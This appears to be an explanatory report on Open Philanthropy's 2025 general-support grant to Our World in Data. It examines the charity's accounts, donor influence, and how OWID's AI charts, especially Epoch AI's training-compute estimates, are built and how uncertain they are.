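# Open Philanthropy's funding of Our World in Data and its artificial intelligence pages

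## The publisher, the funder and the terms used

Our World in Data (OWID) is a free online publication of charts, data and articles on large global problems such as poverty, disease, climate change and artificial intelligence (AI). The economist Max Roser founded it, and the first version went online in 2013. Researchers at the University of Oxford contribute its content, and a UK charity, Global Change Data Lab (GCDL), owns and runs the site. In July 2025 Open Philanthropy, a US grantmaker with a long-standing interest in the risks of advanced AI, recommended a $3 million grant to the charity. OWID's AI charts circulate widely, which raises the question of how far the funding and the charts are connected. Answering it requires an understanding of how the two organisations work and of a few terms from charity accounting and AI research.

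### Our World in Data and the charity behind it

Roser began collecting data for a book in 2011, while working in Brazil. In a history of the project for Our World in Data (2019), Roser wrote that conversations with Tony Atkinson, the Oxford economist of inequality, led him to publish online instead. Atkinson had found a typo in a table in one of his printed books and regretted not having published the book online, where he could have fixed it. Roser built the first versions of the website on nights and weekends and put one online in the summer of 2013, behind a password. It had 202 visitors in its first year. The site opened to the public in May 2014.

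The project has relied on grants and reader donations ever since. The Nuffield Foundation, a London funder of social research, gave it £75,883 to cover the year to November 2015. When that money ran out, 139 readers gave $26,086 within two weeks to keep the site going, and in August 2016 the Gates Foundation made a one-year grant.

The charity came later than the website. By 2018 the researchers were based at the Oxford Martin School, a research institute of the university, and its director, Charles Godfray, suggested that the developers who built the site and its tools should have their own nonprofit. The team incorporated GCDL in December 2018. The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, dates its registration to November 2019 in the *Global Change Data Lab* entry. The entry also reproduces GCDL's objects, the legal statement of the purposes on which a charity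 may spend money. They are to educate the public about changes in living conditions and the environment. GCDL must do this while "observing strict political neutrality", a condition that applies to all its spending, whoever provided the money.

According to Our World in Data's *About* page, the Oxford researchers are the "scientific contributors" and belong to the Oxford Martin Programme on Global Development, while the charity, GCDL, owns, publishes and maintains the website and the data tools. Donors give to the charity, so its accounts cover their donations but not whatever the university itself spends on the researchers.

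The charity is small relative to its readership. Global Change Data Lab's *Trustees' Annual Report and Financial Statements* for 2025 lists an average of 14 employees, one fewer than in 2024, and total spending of £3,157,881. The workforce is probably larger than the headcount suggests, because the charity spent £1.32 million on "professional services", a category it did not break down, compared with £1.09 million on direct staff costs. In the same year it published more than 200 articles, short "data insights" and topic pages, and updated more than 450 datasets.

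The licence explains much of the site's reach. OWID publishes more than 14,000 interactive charts under a Creative Commons licence, which lets anyone copy, adapt and republish them without asking or paying, as long as they credit the source. Most of the underlying data come from outside providers, such as the World Health Organization and the World Bank, whose own terms still apply. Global Change Data Lab counted more than 60 million page views on the site in 2025 and more than 600 million views of its charts on Wikipedia, about ten times as many. These are the charity's own counts, and the auditors' opinion covers only the financial statements.

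### Open Philanthropy and its change of name

Open Philanthropy also dates from 2011. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and of the software company Asana, were then setting up a foundation, Good Ventures, and wanted advice on how to give well. They met GiveWell, an organisation that researches which charities achieve the most with a donation. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our History*, they set up a joint project called GiveWell Labs. GiveWell kept recommending proven global health charities to ordinary donors, while GiveWell Labs looked into any cause, anywhere, that seemed unusually promising for someone with millions or billions to spend. The project became the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014 and shortened its name in late 2019. According to GiveWell (2017), the two organisations legally separated in June 2017, but Tuna sits on GiveWell's board, and GiveWell's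 chief executive, Elie Hassenfeld, sits on the funder's board of managers.

Open Philanthropy chooses causes by how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply, how little philanthropic money it already attracts, and how much difference more money could make. AI met these criteria early, and Open Philanthropy began funding AI safety work in 2015, when few other philanthropists were interested. When the organisation announced its new name, Coefficient Giving (2025), its chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote that advances in AI "hold enormous promise" but could bring unprecedented risks, and that little time remained to put safeguards in place. He named AI alongside lead poisoning, factory farming, housing shortages and engineered pandemics.

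Coefficient Giving's grants for technical AI safety research rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, according to Berger's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). The 2025 figure was less than a sixth of the organisation's total giving of over $1 billion, and it excludes grants for AI policy. AI is one of the funder's main concerns, but a grant from Coefficient Giving is weak evidence of an AI purpose, because it also funds work on global health and economic growth, and OWID publishes on those subjects too.

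Open Philanthropy's grant database described grants as "recommended" rather than "made" or "paid" because of the organisation's legal structure. Open Philanthropy was a group of affiliated organisations, and most of its staff worked for entities that made no grants themselves, an arrangement still in place according to Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure* page. Staff of one company, Open Philanthropy LLC, investigated a possible grant and recommended it. A separate body then awarded the money, and the company's staff handled the payment. The word "recommended" therefore shows who chose a grant but not which body paid for it. Open Philanthropy's *Governance* page named Good Ventures as the most common awarding body. Others were two affiliates of Open Philanthropy and donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a public charity that legally owns the money and receives the donor's suggestions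 for grants.

In practice the adviser and the payer were closely linked. Tuna and Moskovitz provided most of the money and covered Open Philanthropy's running costs. Tuna chaired its board of managers, and Moskovitz was a member. Good Ventures had no employees of its own. Open Philanthropy's communications director wrote in Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) that for most of its history the organisation had worked as "outsourced staff for Good Ventures". By contrast, the recipient GCDL's six trustees for 2025, led by Hetan Shah of the British Academy, include nobody from the funder's boards.

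Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. The main reason was that it had begun to work for other donors, who provided over $200 million of the 2025 total, but outsiders still took it for another name for Good Ventures. The word "open" also no longer fitted as well. In 2014 it had referred partly to an unusual degree of transparency, when staff published notes from nearly every conversation they had with experts. Coefficient Giving conceded that this approach had not scaled well as the organisation grew. The former programmes became funds that other donors can join, and anyone tracing grants will now find a selection of featured grants for each fund instead of one central database. A grant from July 2025 was made under the old name and recorded under the old system.

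### General support and restricted grants

A charity may spend general support on any of its work, but it may spend a restricted grant only on the purpose the donor specified. Global Change Data Lab uses the standard accounting definition of restricted funds, which also includes money that the charity itself raised for a particular purpose.

UK charities show each restricted fund separately in their accounts, with its opening balance, income, spending and closing balance, and a note on its purpose. An outsider can therefore follow the money from the donor to the purpose. General support goes into the charity's unrestricted funds, where it mixes with reader donations and other gifts. Trustees may set aside part of these funds for a particular plan. Accountants call that part "designated" funds, but the plan is the trustees' choice, so an outsider can't infer any donor's wishes from it.

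Suppose a charity runs a website with two pages, a malaria page that costs £70,000 a year and an AI page that costs £30,000. Donor A gives £40,000 for the malaria page only. Donors B and C each give £30,000 as general support. The charity spends A's money on the malaria page, as it must, and uses the £60,000 from B and C to pay the remaining £30,000 for the malaria page and the full cost of the AI page.

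The accounts do not show whether B paid for the AI page. B's £30,000 would cover it exactly, but so would C's, and B's money could equally have gone entirely to malaria. Splitting the cost in proportion would credit B with half of the AI page, or £15,000, but this is a convention for sharing credit and does not correspond to any transaction. B certainly paid for part of the charity's work as a whole.

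Another approach is to ask what would have happened without B's gift, when the charity would have had only £70,000. Its trustees could have closed the AI page and kept the malaria page whole, or kept the AI page and cut the malaria page to the £40,000 that A had given. B's gift made a difference to the AI page only if they would have chosen the first option, and accounts don't show which they would have chosen.

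A restricted grant establishes where a donor's money went, but not always what it changed. If the charity would have found the money for malaria anyway, A's gift frees £40,000 of general funds for other uses, including the AI page. A restriction to a particular page is still good evidence that the donor paid for that page. General support cannot establish this without further evidence, such as a statement by the donor or the charity that they had agreed on that use.

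### Training compute, FLOP and logarithmic axes

OWID's best-known AI charts concern training compute, the total number of calculations that a computer performs to train an AI model. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, such as one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. FLOP is a count of operations, but the similar abbreviation FLOPS often means operations per second. If 1,000 chips each perform 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second for a million seconds (about eleven and a half days), the training compute is 1,000 × 10<sup>14</sup> × 1,000,000 = 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. Developers often keep the inputs to this calculation private, so outsiders have to estimate them.

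Such numbers differ too much for an ordinary chart. If the largest model on it took 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, a model that took 10<sup>24</sup> would stand at one hundredth of the height, and anything much smaller would look like zero. Chart-makers therefore use a logarithmic axis, where each equal step up multiplies the value by the same factor, usually ten. Growth at a constant percentage rate then appears as a straight line. However, large differences look small on this axis, and two points close together near the top may differ by more calculations than all the models below them used together.

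The figures for these charts come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that maintains a database of AI models with estimates of the compute used to train them.

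## What the grant records and accounts show

### The July 2025 grant

Open Philanthropy's short database entry for the $3 million grant describes it as general support over three years. According to the entry, OWID planned to keep its existing content up to date, expand its research and writing, and make its research available for large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

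None of these plans mentions OWID's pages about AI. Language models appear in the entry as a new way for people to reach OWID's data, which could be about child mortality as easily as computer chips. Global Change Data Lab had its own reasons to pursue this. In its report for 2025, it wrote that AI tools increasingly use its work. It saw a chance to reach more people but had questions about whether the tools would credit the data and reproduce them accurately. The other two plans cover every topic on the site, so OWID could spend part of the grant on its AI pages, or none of it, and still keep to the entry.

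A funder can state its hopes for a general support grant without restricting how the money is used. The Gates Foundation did so in 2019, when it committed $1 million to GCDL. According to InfluenceWatch, a website that profiles nonprofits and their donors, the foundation described this money as "general operating support" but also wanted more content on global health and development. GCDL recorded this first Gates grant as unrestricted in its accounts, and only the later Gates money came with restrictions.

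When a grant had a narrower purpose, Open Philanthropy usually stated it in the title. Good Ventures' *Grants Database* lists $12,545 in June 2025 for an "AI Governance Workshop" at a machine learning conference. Longterm Wiki's *Epoch — AI Worldview Investigations* also lists a grant to a publisher, $3 million in March 2022 for "Short-form Video Content" by Kurzgesagt, a studio that makes animated educational videos. A grant for OWID's AI pages could have been titled the same way, but no known grant record names them.

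### Who gives the charity its money

GCDL's accounts point the same way. The table sets out its income for the two most recent years, with the shares rounded.

| Source of income | 2024 | 2025 | Share of 2025 income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gates Foundation, restricted | £1,544,521 | £1,471,108 | 32% |
| Wellcome Trust, restricted | £447,198 | £467,502 | 10% |
| Other restricted grants | £881,048 | £0 | 0% |
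| Unrestricted grants and external donations | £944,708 | £2,214,518 | 49% |
| Reader donations | £315,623 | £277,729 | 6% |
| Investment income | £110,714 | £120,619 | 3% |
| Total | £4,243,812 | £4,551,476 | 100% |

None of the restricted money was for AI. The Gates grant supports "core project activities" until early 2027, with an emphasis on public health and development. Wellcome, a London foundation that funds health research, is paying until 2030 for work on mental health, infectious disease and the effects of climate change. The other restricted income in 2024 came from three funders. Global Change Data Lab lists the purposes of this funding as climate and energy data, resources on democracy and human rights, and charts from the Global Flourishing Study, a survey of well-being. The purpose of the Gates grant is broad enough that it may have paid for software the AI pages share with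 the rest of the site.

If the charity counted any of Open Philanthropy's grant as income in 2025, it must have put it under unrestricted grants and external donations, because every restricted fund has another donor's name on it. That line made up almost half of the year's income, and the accounts do not name its donors. Our World in Data has directed readers who want to know about its grants to the trustees' annual report. The 2025 report names Gates and Wellcome but not Open Philanthropy, although Open Philanthropy's grant, at $1 million a year, is larger than Wellcome's annual contribution. Our World in Data also announced the Wellcome money in an article that quoted Wellcome's head of data for science and health.

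Our World in Data's *Frequently asked questions* page says that most of its funding comes from unrestricted donations. That was true of its income in 2025, when 57% was unrestricted, but not in 2024, when only 32% was. It was not true of spending in either year, because restricted grants paid for 64% of what the charity spent in 2024 and 67% in 2025.

### How large the grant is

The grant's share of the charity's budget depends on how the money is divided over time. Divided evenly, it comes to $1 million a year, or about £0.74 million at $1.35 to the pound. That is 16% of GCDL's income in 2025 and 23% of its spending. By this measure, Open Philanthropy is a major donor but gives about half as much as the Gates Foundation.

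If GCDL instead booked all three years at once, the full $3 million (about £2.22 million) would be 49% of its 2025 income and equivalent to 70% of that year's spending. Open Philanthropy would then have been the charity's largest source of income that year, well ahead of Gates, and none of the grant would be left to book in 2026 or 2027.

Either treatment could follow from GCDL's accounting policy. The charity counts a grant as income when it has a legal right to the money and has met any performance conditions, even if the cash has not arrived. If the agreement promised $3 million outright, with payments scheduled over three years, GCDL would record the whole sum as income on signing and show the unpaid part as money owed to it. If each payment instead depended on satisfactory progress, GCDL would record the payments one at a time.

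Some figures suggest that the charity booked the whole grant in 2025. Unrestricted grants and external donations rose by £1.27 million between 2024 and 2025, much more than one year's share of the Open Philanthropy grant. Their 2025 total, £2,214,518, is also within £8,000 of the estimated sterling value of the full $3 million. But if that total included the whole grant, all other foundations and major donors together gave almost nothing in unrestricted grants that year, even though £944,708 came in under the same heading the year before. A slightly different exchange rate would change the estimated sterling value by tens of thousands of pounds.

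At the end of 2025, GCDL's balance sheet showed £1.01 million in prepayments and accrued income, which includes grants booked but not yet received. If GCDL booked the full £2.22 million, at most £1.01 million of it was still unpaid, so GCDL must have received more than half of the three-year grant within about six months. That is possible, but the balance sheet rules out the simplest explanation, that GCDL booked the whole grant at once and received a third each year.

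The way GCDL recorded its other long grants suggests that it booked Open Philanthropy's year by year. Wellcome's funding runs until 2030, but the charity recorded only £447,198 of it in 2024 and £467,502 in 2025. It renewed the Gates grant in 2024 for a period ending in 2027 and recorded similar amounts in both years. However, restricted grants tend to have more conditions than general support, so the charity may have had good reason to record Open Philanthropy's money differently. GCDL's accounts don't include the grant agreement or a list of unrestricted donors with amounts, either of which would settle the question.

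GCDL's accounts show that it spent £1,037,871 from its unrestricted funds in 2025, slightly less than the £1,055,199 it spent in 2024. These funds took in £2.61 million that year, and the charity kept the difference. It raised its general reserve, which is meant to keep the site online if other income falls short, from about £0.5 million to £1.68 million. It carried forward another £3.48 million for future plans.

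Total spending rose by £264,502, or 9%, but the entire increase was paid from restricted funds. Open Philanthropy's grant therefore can't have paid for any visible expansion of OWID's work before the end of 2025, on AI or anything else. It may still have let the trustees keep projects they would otherwise have cut. The accounts list all of GCDL's charitable work as a single activity, "educational platforms", and do not split the cost by topic.

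### Other money from funders concerned with AI

Another OWID donor, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, also has an interest in AI risk and has funded AI safety work for many years. He gave $300,000 in 2024 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises grant rounds for him and other donors. GCDL had no restricted fund in his or the Fund's name in 2024 or 2025, so it probably treated this as unrestricted money too. If it recorded the gift in 2024, Tallinn provided about a quarter of that year's unrestricted grants and external donations.

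Open Philanthropy has given much more to Epoch AI, the source of OWID's training compute figures, than to OWID. It recommended $1.96 million for general support in June 2022 and $6.92 million in April 2023. It also lists $188,558 for Epoch AI's "worldview investigations" related to AI, and a two-year grant of $4,132,488 made in February 2025. The four grants total $13.2 million, more than four times the OWID grant. The 2025 grant alone provides about $2.07 million a year, twice what OWID gets.

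Three of these four grants were for general support, as OWID's was. Epoch AI studies little besides AI, so a donor who gives it unrestricted money knows roughly what the money will pay for. Good Ventures' *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)* gives the purpose as "research on the trajectory and impact of AI" and places the grant under potential risks from advanced AI. OWID covers a much wider range of topics, so the general support label doesn't show what the money would pay for there.

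Open Philanthropy's clearest financial link to OWID's AI charts is therefore its funding of Epoch AI, which produces the figures. This funding helped to sustain Epoch AI for three years before the OWID grant. It is unclear how much went into the database, because the grants do not divide the money between that and Epoch AI's forecasts and research papers.

### Whether donors influence the content

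Since July 2025, one funder has supported both OWID and the main supplier of its AI data, Epoch AI. A sceptic could reasonably worry that OWID will give AI more space to please a donor, or will hesitate to criticise or replace Epoch AI's estimates. Readers who see an Epoch AI estimate on an Oxford-linked website may also take this as an independent endorsement, without knowing that both organisations receive money from the same source.

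By July 2025 OWID had been covering AI with Epoch AI's data for more than two and a half years, which counts against the idea that the 2025 grant brought AI onto the site. Ed Mathieu, then OWID's head of data and research, described the late 2022 launch in *AMA* (2023), a question session on the Effective Altruism Forum. The forum is the discussion site of a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. OWID had published a topic page, five articles and 29 charts, and Mathieu was delighted to "give a platform to the excellent data published by Epoch". No record of an earlier unrestricted gift from Open Philanthropy has come to light, though one would not necessarily appear in the charity's accounts.

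In the same session, under the heading *To what degree is the content on OWID decided by OWID*, a reader raised a similar question about another donor. The reader pointed out that Longview, a philanthropic adviser, had given OWID money and that OWID had later published work on longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future should be a moral priority. Mathieu replied that the Longview grant dated from 2020, was unrestricted and paid for website improvements. The longtermism article appeared about two years later, and he called it "entirely disconnected" from the donation.

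Mathieu also said that donors attach restricted grants to broad outputs, such as "improving our content on democracy", and never tell OWID's staff what the data should show. They do not review the work before publication. About once a year, OWID sends them a report with links to what it has already put online. The site's current policy similarly states that no funder has editorial oversight or control, and that OWID applies for restricted grants only on topics that already interest it and that it has the expertise to cover.

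These are OWID's own assurances, and outsiders can't check them against its correspondence with donors. They also mostly concern what a page contains. A donor who pays for more content on democracy still influences how much OWID publishes on it, even without seeing a draft. Restricted grants from Gates and Wellcome probably affect the balance of topics on the site more than Open Philanthropy's general support does, because that support isn't tied to a topic.

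Mathieu conceded one indirect connection in the Longview case. OWID wrote about longtermism because it cared about humanity's long-term future, and Longview gave to OWID because it saw that concern. The same could be true of AI. Mathieu said that OWID broadly follows the effective altruist framework for choosing topics, with some changes. It asks whether a problem is large, whether there are good enough data to cover it, and whether others already cover it accurately. Open Philanthropy picks its causes by similar tests, so the two could easily have chosen AI independently. By June 2023 Mathieu and his colleagues were "even more convinced" than before that AI was one of the world's largest problems.

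This kind of agreement makes direct pressure less necessary as an explanation, but funding still matters. Donors who fund publishers with similar priorities help those publishers grow, so the public sees more of their work than it otherwise would, even if the donors change nothing in it.

A funder's leverage also depends on how badly the charity needs its next grant. At the end of 2025 GCDL had unrestricted reserves of £5.16 million, enough to cover about 20 months of total spending at that year's rate. Even if those reserves included the full Open Philanthropy grant, unspent, the £2.94 million left after subtracting it would last about 11 months. The charity also has two other large funders, one of them committed until 2030. It could survive if Open Philanthropy declined to renew its grant, although it might have to shrink.

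Open data also offer some protection. Outsiders can download the numbers behind OWID's charts and compare them with Epoch AI's database, so they have a fair chance of catching an altered or mistaken figure. They would find it much harder to detect bias in what OWID chose to chart.

There is little published criticism of OWID's donors. InfluenceWatch lists several of them as of 2022, including the German billionaire Susanne Klatten, the Musk Foundation and the Centre for Effective Altruism, and its profile of OWID calls the Gates Foundation "left-of-center". A list of donors with a political label attached is weak evidence of influence. Stronger evidence would be a chart or article that OWID changed, or a topic it dropped, at a donor's request.

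In the risk section of their 2025 report, Global Change Data Lab's trustees warned that "the loss of any single major funder" could seriously affect the charity's ability to operate and plan ahead. The 2024 risk section had no such warning. The trustees presented the loss of a funder as a financial risk and did not connect it with editorial independence. Their checks on large donors likewise focus on fraud and money laundering. They list perceived bias separately, as a risk to the charity's reputation, and the remedies they offer are strict standards for data sourcing and editorial review.

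## What the AI pages contain and where their figures come from

### The topic page and its dates

Most of OWID's work on AI was online before Open Philanthropy recommended its grant in July 2025. The main entry point is the topic page *Artificial Intelligence*, by Edouard Mathieu, Charlie Giattino, Veronika Samborska and Max Roser. In the introduction, they write that AI has "immense potential for good" but also high risks. They object that a "small group of entrepreneurs and engineers" decides how it develops, and they want to change this by helping the wider public take part. The page also has charts, short "data insights" and six longer articles.

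The recommended citation for the page is dated 2023, but Mathieu says the page went online in late 2022 with five articles. Two of them are dated December 2022, and the other three are dated February and March 2023. The later dates probably mark revisions. Roser's article on expert forecasts, Our World in Data's *AI timelines* (2023), is dated 7 February but gives forecasts as they stood "at the time of writing, in November 2022". The sixth article, by Samborska, was published on 20 January 2025, about six months before the grant.

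In October 2026 the page still listed only these six. OWID had published new work on AI since the grant, but it filed Hannah Ritchie's July 2026 article, *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?*, under energy. It also added a chart, *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI*, with figures from a Microsoft report on the first quarter of 2026. In *AI leaders say they want transparency* (7 December 2026), Ritchie, Esteban Ortiz-Ospina and Bachler called for AI companies to publish their training compute.

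Some of the older articles are out of date. In March 2026, the online version of Roser's *The brief history of artificial intelligence* (2022) still said that AI systems could not yet produce "long, coherent texts", which had been untrue for years. One of the plans in the grant entry was to keep existing content up to date, but on the AI pages OWID has updated the charts much more than the articles.

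### The charts and their suppliers

OWID's best-known AI charts track models' training compute, amount of training data, and number of parameters (the values that training adjusts). All three use Epoch AI's database, which OWID last downloaded on 26 November 2026 for the current version of the compute chart, *Notable AI models*. In OWID's *Scaling up* (2025), Samborska put the largest training run then in the data at 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. A high-end graphics card running at full capacity would need about 45,000 years to do that many calculations.

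Roser's history of AI includes a chart of AI capabilities, based on test scores in areas such as handwriting recognition and language understanding. It sets the first AI score in each area to –100 and human performance to zero. By 2022 AI systems had passed zero in every area shown, so the chart is of little use for measuring progress since then. Its slopes can also be misleading because, as Roser pointed out in a note, a line looks steeper if researchers began comparing machines with humans late, when the machines were already improving quickly. In May 2025, two months before the grant, Our World in Data published a data insight that used a newer measure, the length of the software tasks that AI can complete.

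The main investment chart, Our World in Data's *Global external corporate deals involving AI companies, by type* (2026), covers 2013 to 2025. Its figures come from the data firm Quid through Stanford University's annual AI Index report, and the site updated them on 20 April 2026. They include mergers and acquisitions, private investments of more than $1.5 million, public offerings and minority stakes. They exclude publicly traded companies and all internal spending, such as the money a large technology company puts into its own data centres. In an earlier Our World in Data article, *Artificial intelligence has advanced despite having few resources dedicated to its development*, Roser reported that investment in 2021 was about 30 times its level eight years earlier.

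OWID's only substantial change to these figures is converting them into 2021 dollars. It adjusts for inflation using US consumer prices because no price index exists for the things AI companies buy. The adjusted figures show what else investors could have bought with the money, but not how much AI development it paid for. Computing has become much cheaper, so the chart probably understates growth in what each year's investment could buy.

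The research charts show the number of scholarly publications on AI, using data from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Our World in Data adds up CSET's country figures to get the regional and world totals in *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence*, so these totals leave out any country CSET does not cover. CSET updates its figures at least once a quarter, but in September 2025 a per-person version of the chart (Our World in Data, 2025) still used data downloaded that April.

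For its chart on the use of generative AI, Our World in Data copied the world figure from Microsoft's report because a simple average of the country figures would not reproduce it. Microsoft weighted countries by population and filled some gaps with regional estimates. Microsoft also sells generative AI, so an independent survey would be a useful check.

### From an AI model to a point on the chart

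The training-compute chart begins with Epoch AI's choice of models. Epoch AI's *Records* counts 3,731 in the database, of which 1,128 are "notable". According to Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, a model qualifies as notable if it meets any one of several tests:

- it was the best model of its time at a task of genuine interest
- its publication has more than 5,000 citations
- it had more than a million monthly users
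- its training cost more than $1 million in 2023 dollars, or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater
- it was historically important, or Epoch AI's staff judge it equally notable for another reason.

Epoch AI gives a lower citation threshold, 1,000, on the database's overview page. With either threshold, the tests generally favour large models. When a developer releases several sizes of one model, Epoch AI also prefers the version that used the most compute. The chart therefore shows how compute grew among prominent models, not AI models in general. The whole database has only 215 models from before 2010, so coverage of the early decades is thin.

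Epoch AI has a compute figure for 1,429 of the 3,731 models. If the developer has published the figure, Epoch AI enters it. Otherwise, according to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, its researchers use one of two main methods to estimate it.

One starts from the hardware. They multiply the number of chips by the training time and by each chip's top speed, then reduce the result because chips in large training runs typically reach only 30–50% of that speed. The other method counts operations. For the most common type of language model the formula is

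training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training examples × passes through the data.

The 6 is approximately the number of operations per parameter for each example. Producing an output takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four.

Two ways of estimating training compute give similar results for Llama 2-70B, a language model that Meta released on 18 July 2023. Meta disclosed that training took 1,720,320 chip-hours. If the chips ran at 40% of their top speed of 311.84 trillion operations a second, that comes to 7.7 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. The model has 70 billion parameters and made one pass through 2 trillion tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process, so the formula gives 6 × (70 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (2 × 10<sup>12</sup>) = 8.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. The two estimates differ by about 9%, and Epoch AI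 records a value between them, 8.1 × 10<sup>23</sup>.

When a developer discloses too little for either method, Epoch AI may estimate compute from test scores. It fits a curve to models whose compute and scores are both known, then finds the compute that would normally produce the new model's scores. This assumes that the new model turns compute into performance about as efficiently as the others did. Epoch AI tells researchers to exclude these estimates when they study how compute affects test scores, because the reasoning would be circular.

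OWID does not re-estimate these figures. Its main addition to the current chart is to colour each point by whether the developer reported the figure or Epoch AI estimated it. The colour does not show how reliable the figure is. OWID counts a figure as reported if Epoch AI lists "reported" among its methods, and as an estimate otherwise. Llama 2-70B counts as an estimate because Epoch AI lists only hardware and operation counting for it, even though Meta published nearly everything needed for the calculation.

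The chart plots Llama 2-70B at July 2023, just below the line for 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Each gridline represents a thousand times the compute of the one below.

### How far off the figures can be

Epoch AI gives each model one of three confidence labels. Each label corresponds to a 90% interval, a range that should contain the true value nine times out of ten. The last column of the table converts the error into time, using Samborska's finding that training compute has doubled every six months since 2010.

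| Label | Typical basis | Possible error, up or down | Equivalent growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | Published technical details | Factor of 3 | About 10 months |
| Likely | A detailed leak or the size of a data centre | Factor of 10 | About 20 months |
| Speculative | Comparison with similar models | Factor of 31 | About 30 months |

The top of a speculative figure's range is nearly 1,000 times the bottom, which is the distance between two gridlines. This hardly affects the long-run trend, which rises from about a thousand FLOP in 1950 to more than 10<sup>25</sup>. But it matters a great deal when comparing two recent models, because the one that appears larger may have used less compute. The figure for OpenAI's GPT-4 is speculative because Epoch AI had to rely on second-hand reports of its hardware and training time.

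Charts have described this uncertainty very differently. One made for TIME magazine gave the error as a factor of 2, or a factor of 5 for some recent models. As late as April 2026, Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems, by domain* described its figures only as estimates "albeit with some uncertainty". The current chart page gives all three of Epoch AI's intervals, and the December 2026 article states that estimates can be off "by a factor of 30 or more".

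The larger number applies only to the speculative figures, so it does not mean that every estimate became less accurate. Epoch AI's *Changelog* dates the 90% definition to June 2024. But anyone who applied the factor of 5 to GPT-4 would have been far too confident. The words "or more" are justified because a 90% interval should miss the true value about one time in ten.

OWID has no second source to check Epoch AI's training compute estimates against, so an error in them would also appear in OWID's chart. In the energy article, by contrast, Ritchie compared the International Energy Agency's figure for data-centre electricity in 2025, 485 terawatt-hours, with one about 60% higher from S&P Global. She traced much of the gap to cryptocurrency mining, which only S&P Global included.

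### What the main articles argue

Roser's history of AI runs from Theseus, a robotic mouse that Claude Shannon built in 1950, to the image generators and language models of 2022. Its main evidence is the compute chart, which shows that training compute doubled about every 20 months for six decades and about every six months after 2010. Roser saw no sign that growth was about to stop. He concluded that the biggest changes were still to come and that everyone should be able to form an opinion about them. OWID was building its collection of AI metrics to help people do that.

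The article on timelines covers expert forecasts of when AI will match humans. In a 2022 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, half of 356 experts gave a date before 2061 for an even chance of AI that does every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Roser warned against relying too heavily on this result because only 17% of the experts contacted had replied and the wording of questions had a large effect. In an earlier edition of the survey, the average forecast moved from 2061 to 2138 when researchers asked about the full automation of labour, a logically similar question. Roser concluded that experts disagreed widely but most took very powerful AI seriously.

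Roser also devoted a section to the work of Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy. Cotra had estimated how much compute it would take to train an AI system that could transform the world as the Industrial Revolution did, and when someone could afford it. Her central estimate was 2050 in 2020, and she moved it to 2040 in 2022. Roser called the study "detailed and influential" and recommended reading it in full. OWID was presenting the funder's research to a wide audience more than two years before the 2025 grant. That shows a shared interest, but Roser disclosed Cotra's employer, reported her wide uncertainty and set her forecast beside surveys and a public forecasting site that reached broadly similar dates.

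Samborska's article explains why the compute chart might matter. She argued that developers have made models more capable largely by increasing compute, data and parameters together, because more data requires a larger model, which needs more compute. The training data of notable models had doubled every nine to ten months since 2010, and their parameters about every year. She was also concerned that larger models might suddenly gain harmful abilities, though according to a note, some apparent jumps may come from how researchers measure performance. Samborska promised monthly updates of the key metrics, but OWID has not kept strictly to that schedule, and the chart online in mid-April 2026 used data from 7 March.

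### The call for compute disclosure

Samborska's 2025 article largely took it as settled that recent progress was, in the words of its subtitle, "more about building larger systems than making scientific breakthroughs". But in December 2026, Ritchie, Ortiz-Ospina and Bachler wrote that the leading companies have not published the figures needed to tell how much of the progress comes from compute and how much from better ways to design and train models.

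They argue that compute faces physical and political limits that know-how does not. More compute requires advanced chips, which very few factories make, and electricity that local grids may not have. New factories and power plants take years to build, and governments can restrict chip exports or refuse planning permission. If compute has driven most of the progress in AI, these limits could eventually slow it down. If know-how has driven most of it, capabilities could keep improving quickly and leave governments little time to react.

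They compare this with the Industrial Revolution. Growth that came from more people working longer hours would soon have reached a limit, but growth from better machines could continue for much longer. Someone living at the time would have needed to know which was driving growth in order to judge how long it could last.

The compute chart cannot be used to answer the equivalent question about AI, because the most important figures are missing. Ritchie (2026) said in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, a summary on her own site, that half of the models have no compute estimate and that most of these are frontier models, the most advanced of their time. No company had directly reported the compute for the leading models she charted, and almost none of those from the past year had even a crude estimate. The right-hand edge of the chart could therefore suggest a slowdown where there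 was none, because the largest new models are absent.

The article argues that the companies could fix this quickly, since they already track the numbers and their leaders say they favour transparency. It also argues that publication should be compulsory.

Kevin Lacker, a reader of Ritchie's post, raised the best objection. He expected companies to count FLOP in different ways, and he pointed out that an operation on an older chip is not equivalent to one on the newest hardware. Epoch AI's database already has this problem. It does not adjust for number formats, although an operation on a 16-bit number takes fewer computing resources than one on a 32-bit number. Its documentation is also inconsistent about whether the total includes fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. A disclosure rule would have to settle such definitions. Even so, slightly inconsistent figures from the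 companies would probably be better than estimates that may be wrong by a factor of 30, or no estimates.

A harder problem is that one number per model would not be enough to separate compute from know-how. Researchers would also need a consistent measure of capability, to see how much compute models of different ages need for the same performance. A figure for the final training run also leaves out the compute companies use on the experiments that produce the know-how. A month earlier, Lifland (2026) proposed something closer to what researchers would need in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*. Companies would report how they divide their compute between AI research, safety research and serving customers, and outside auditors would check the reports. This would reveal more, but companies would need time to put it in place.

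This article calls for policy more openly than OWID's earlier AI articles, and it appeared 17 months after the grant. The timing is weak evidence that the funder influenced it, because OWID had an obvious reason of its own to ask for the data. Its best-known AI chart was losing the models that readers most wanted to see.

### Tools for language models

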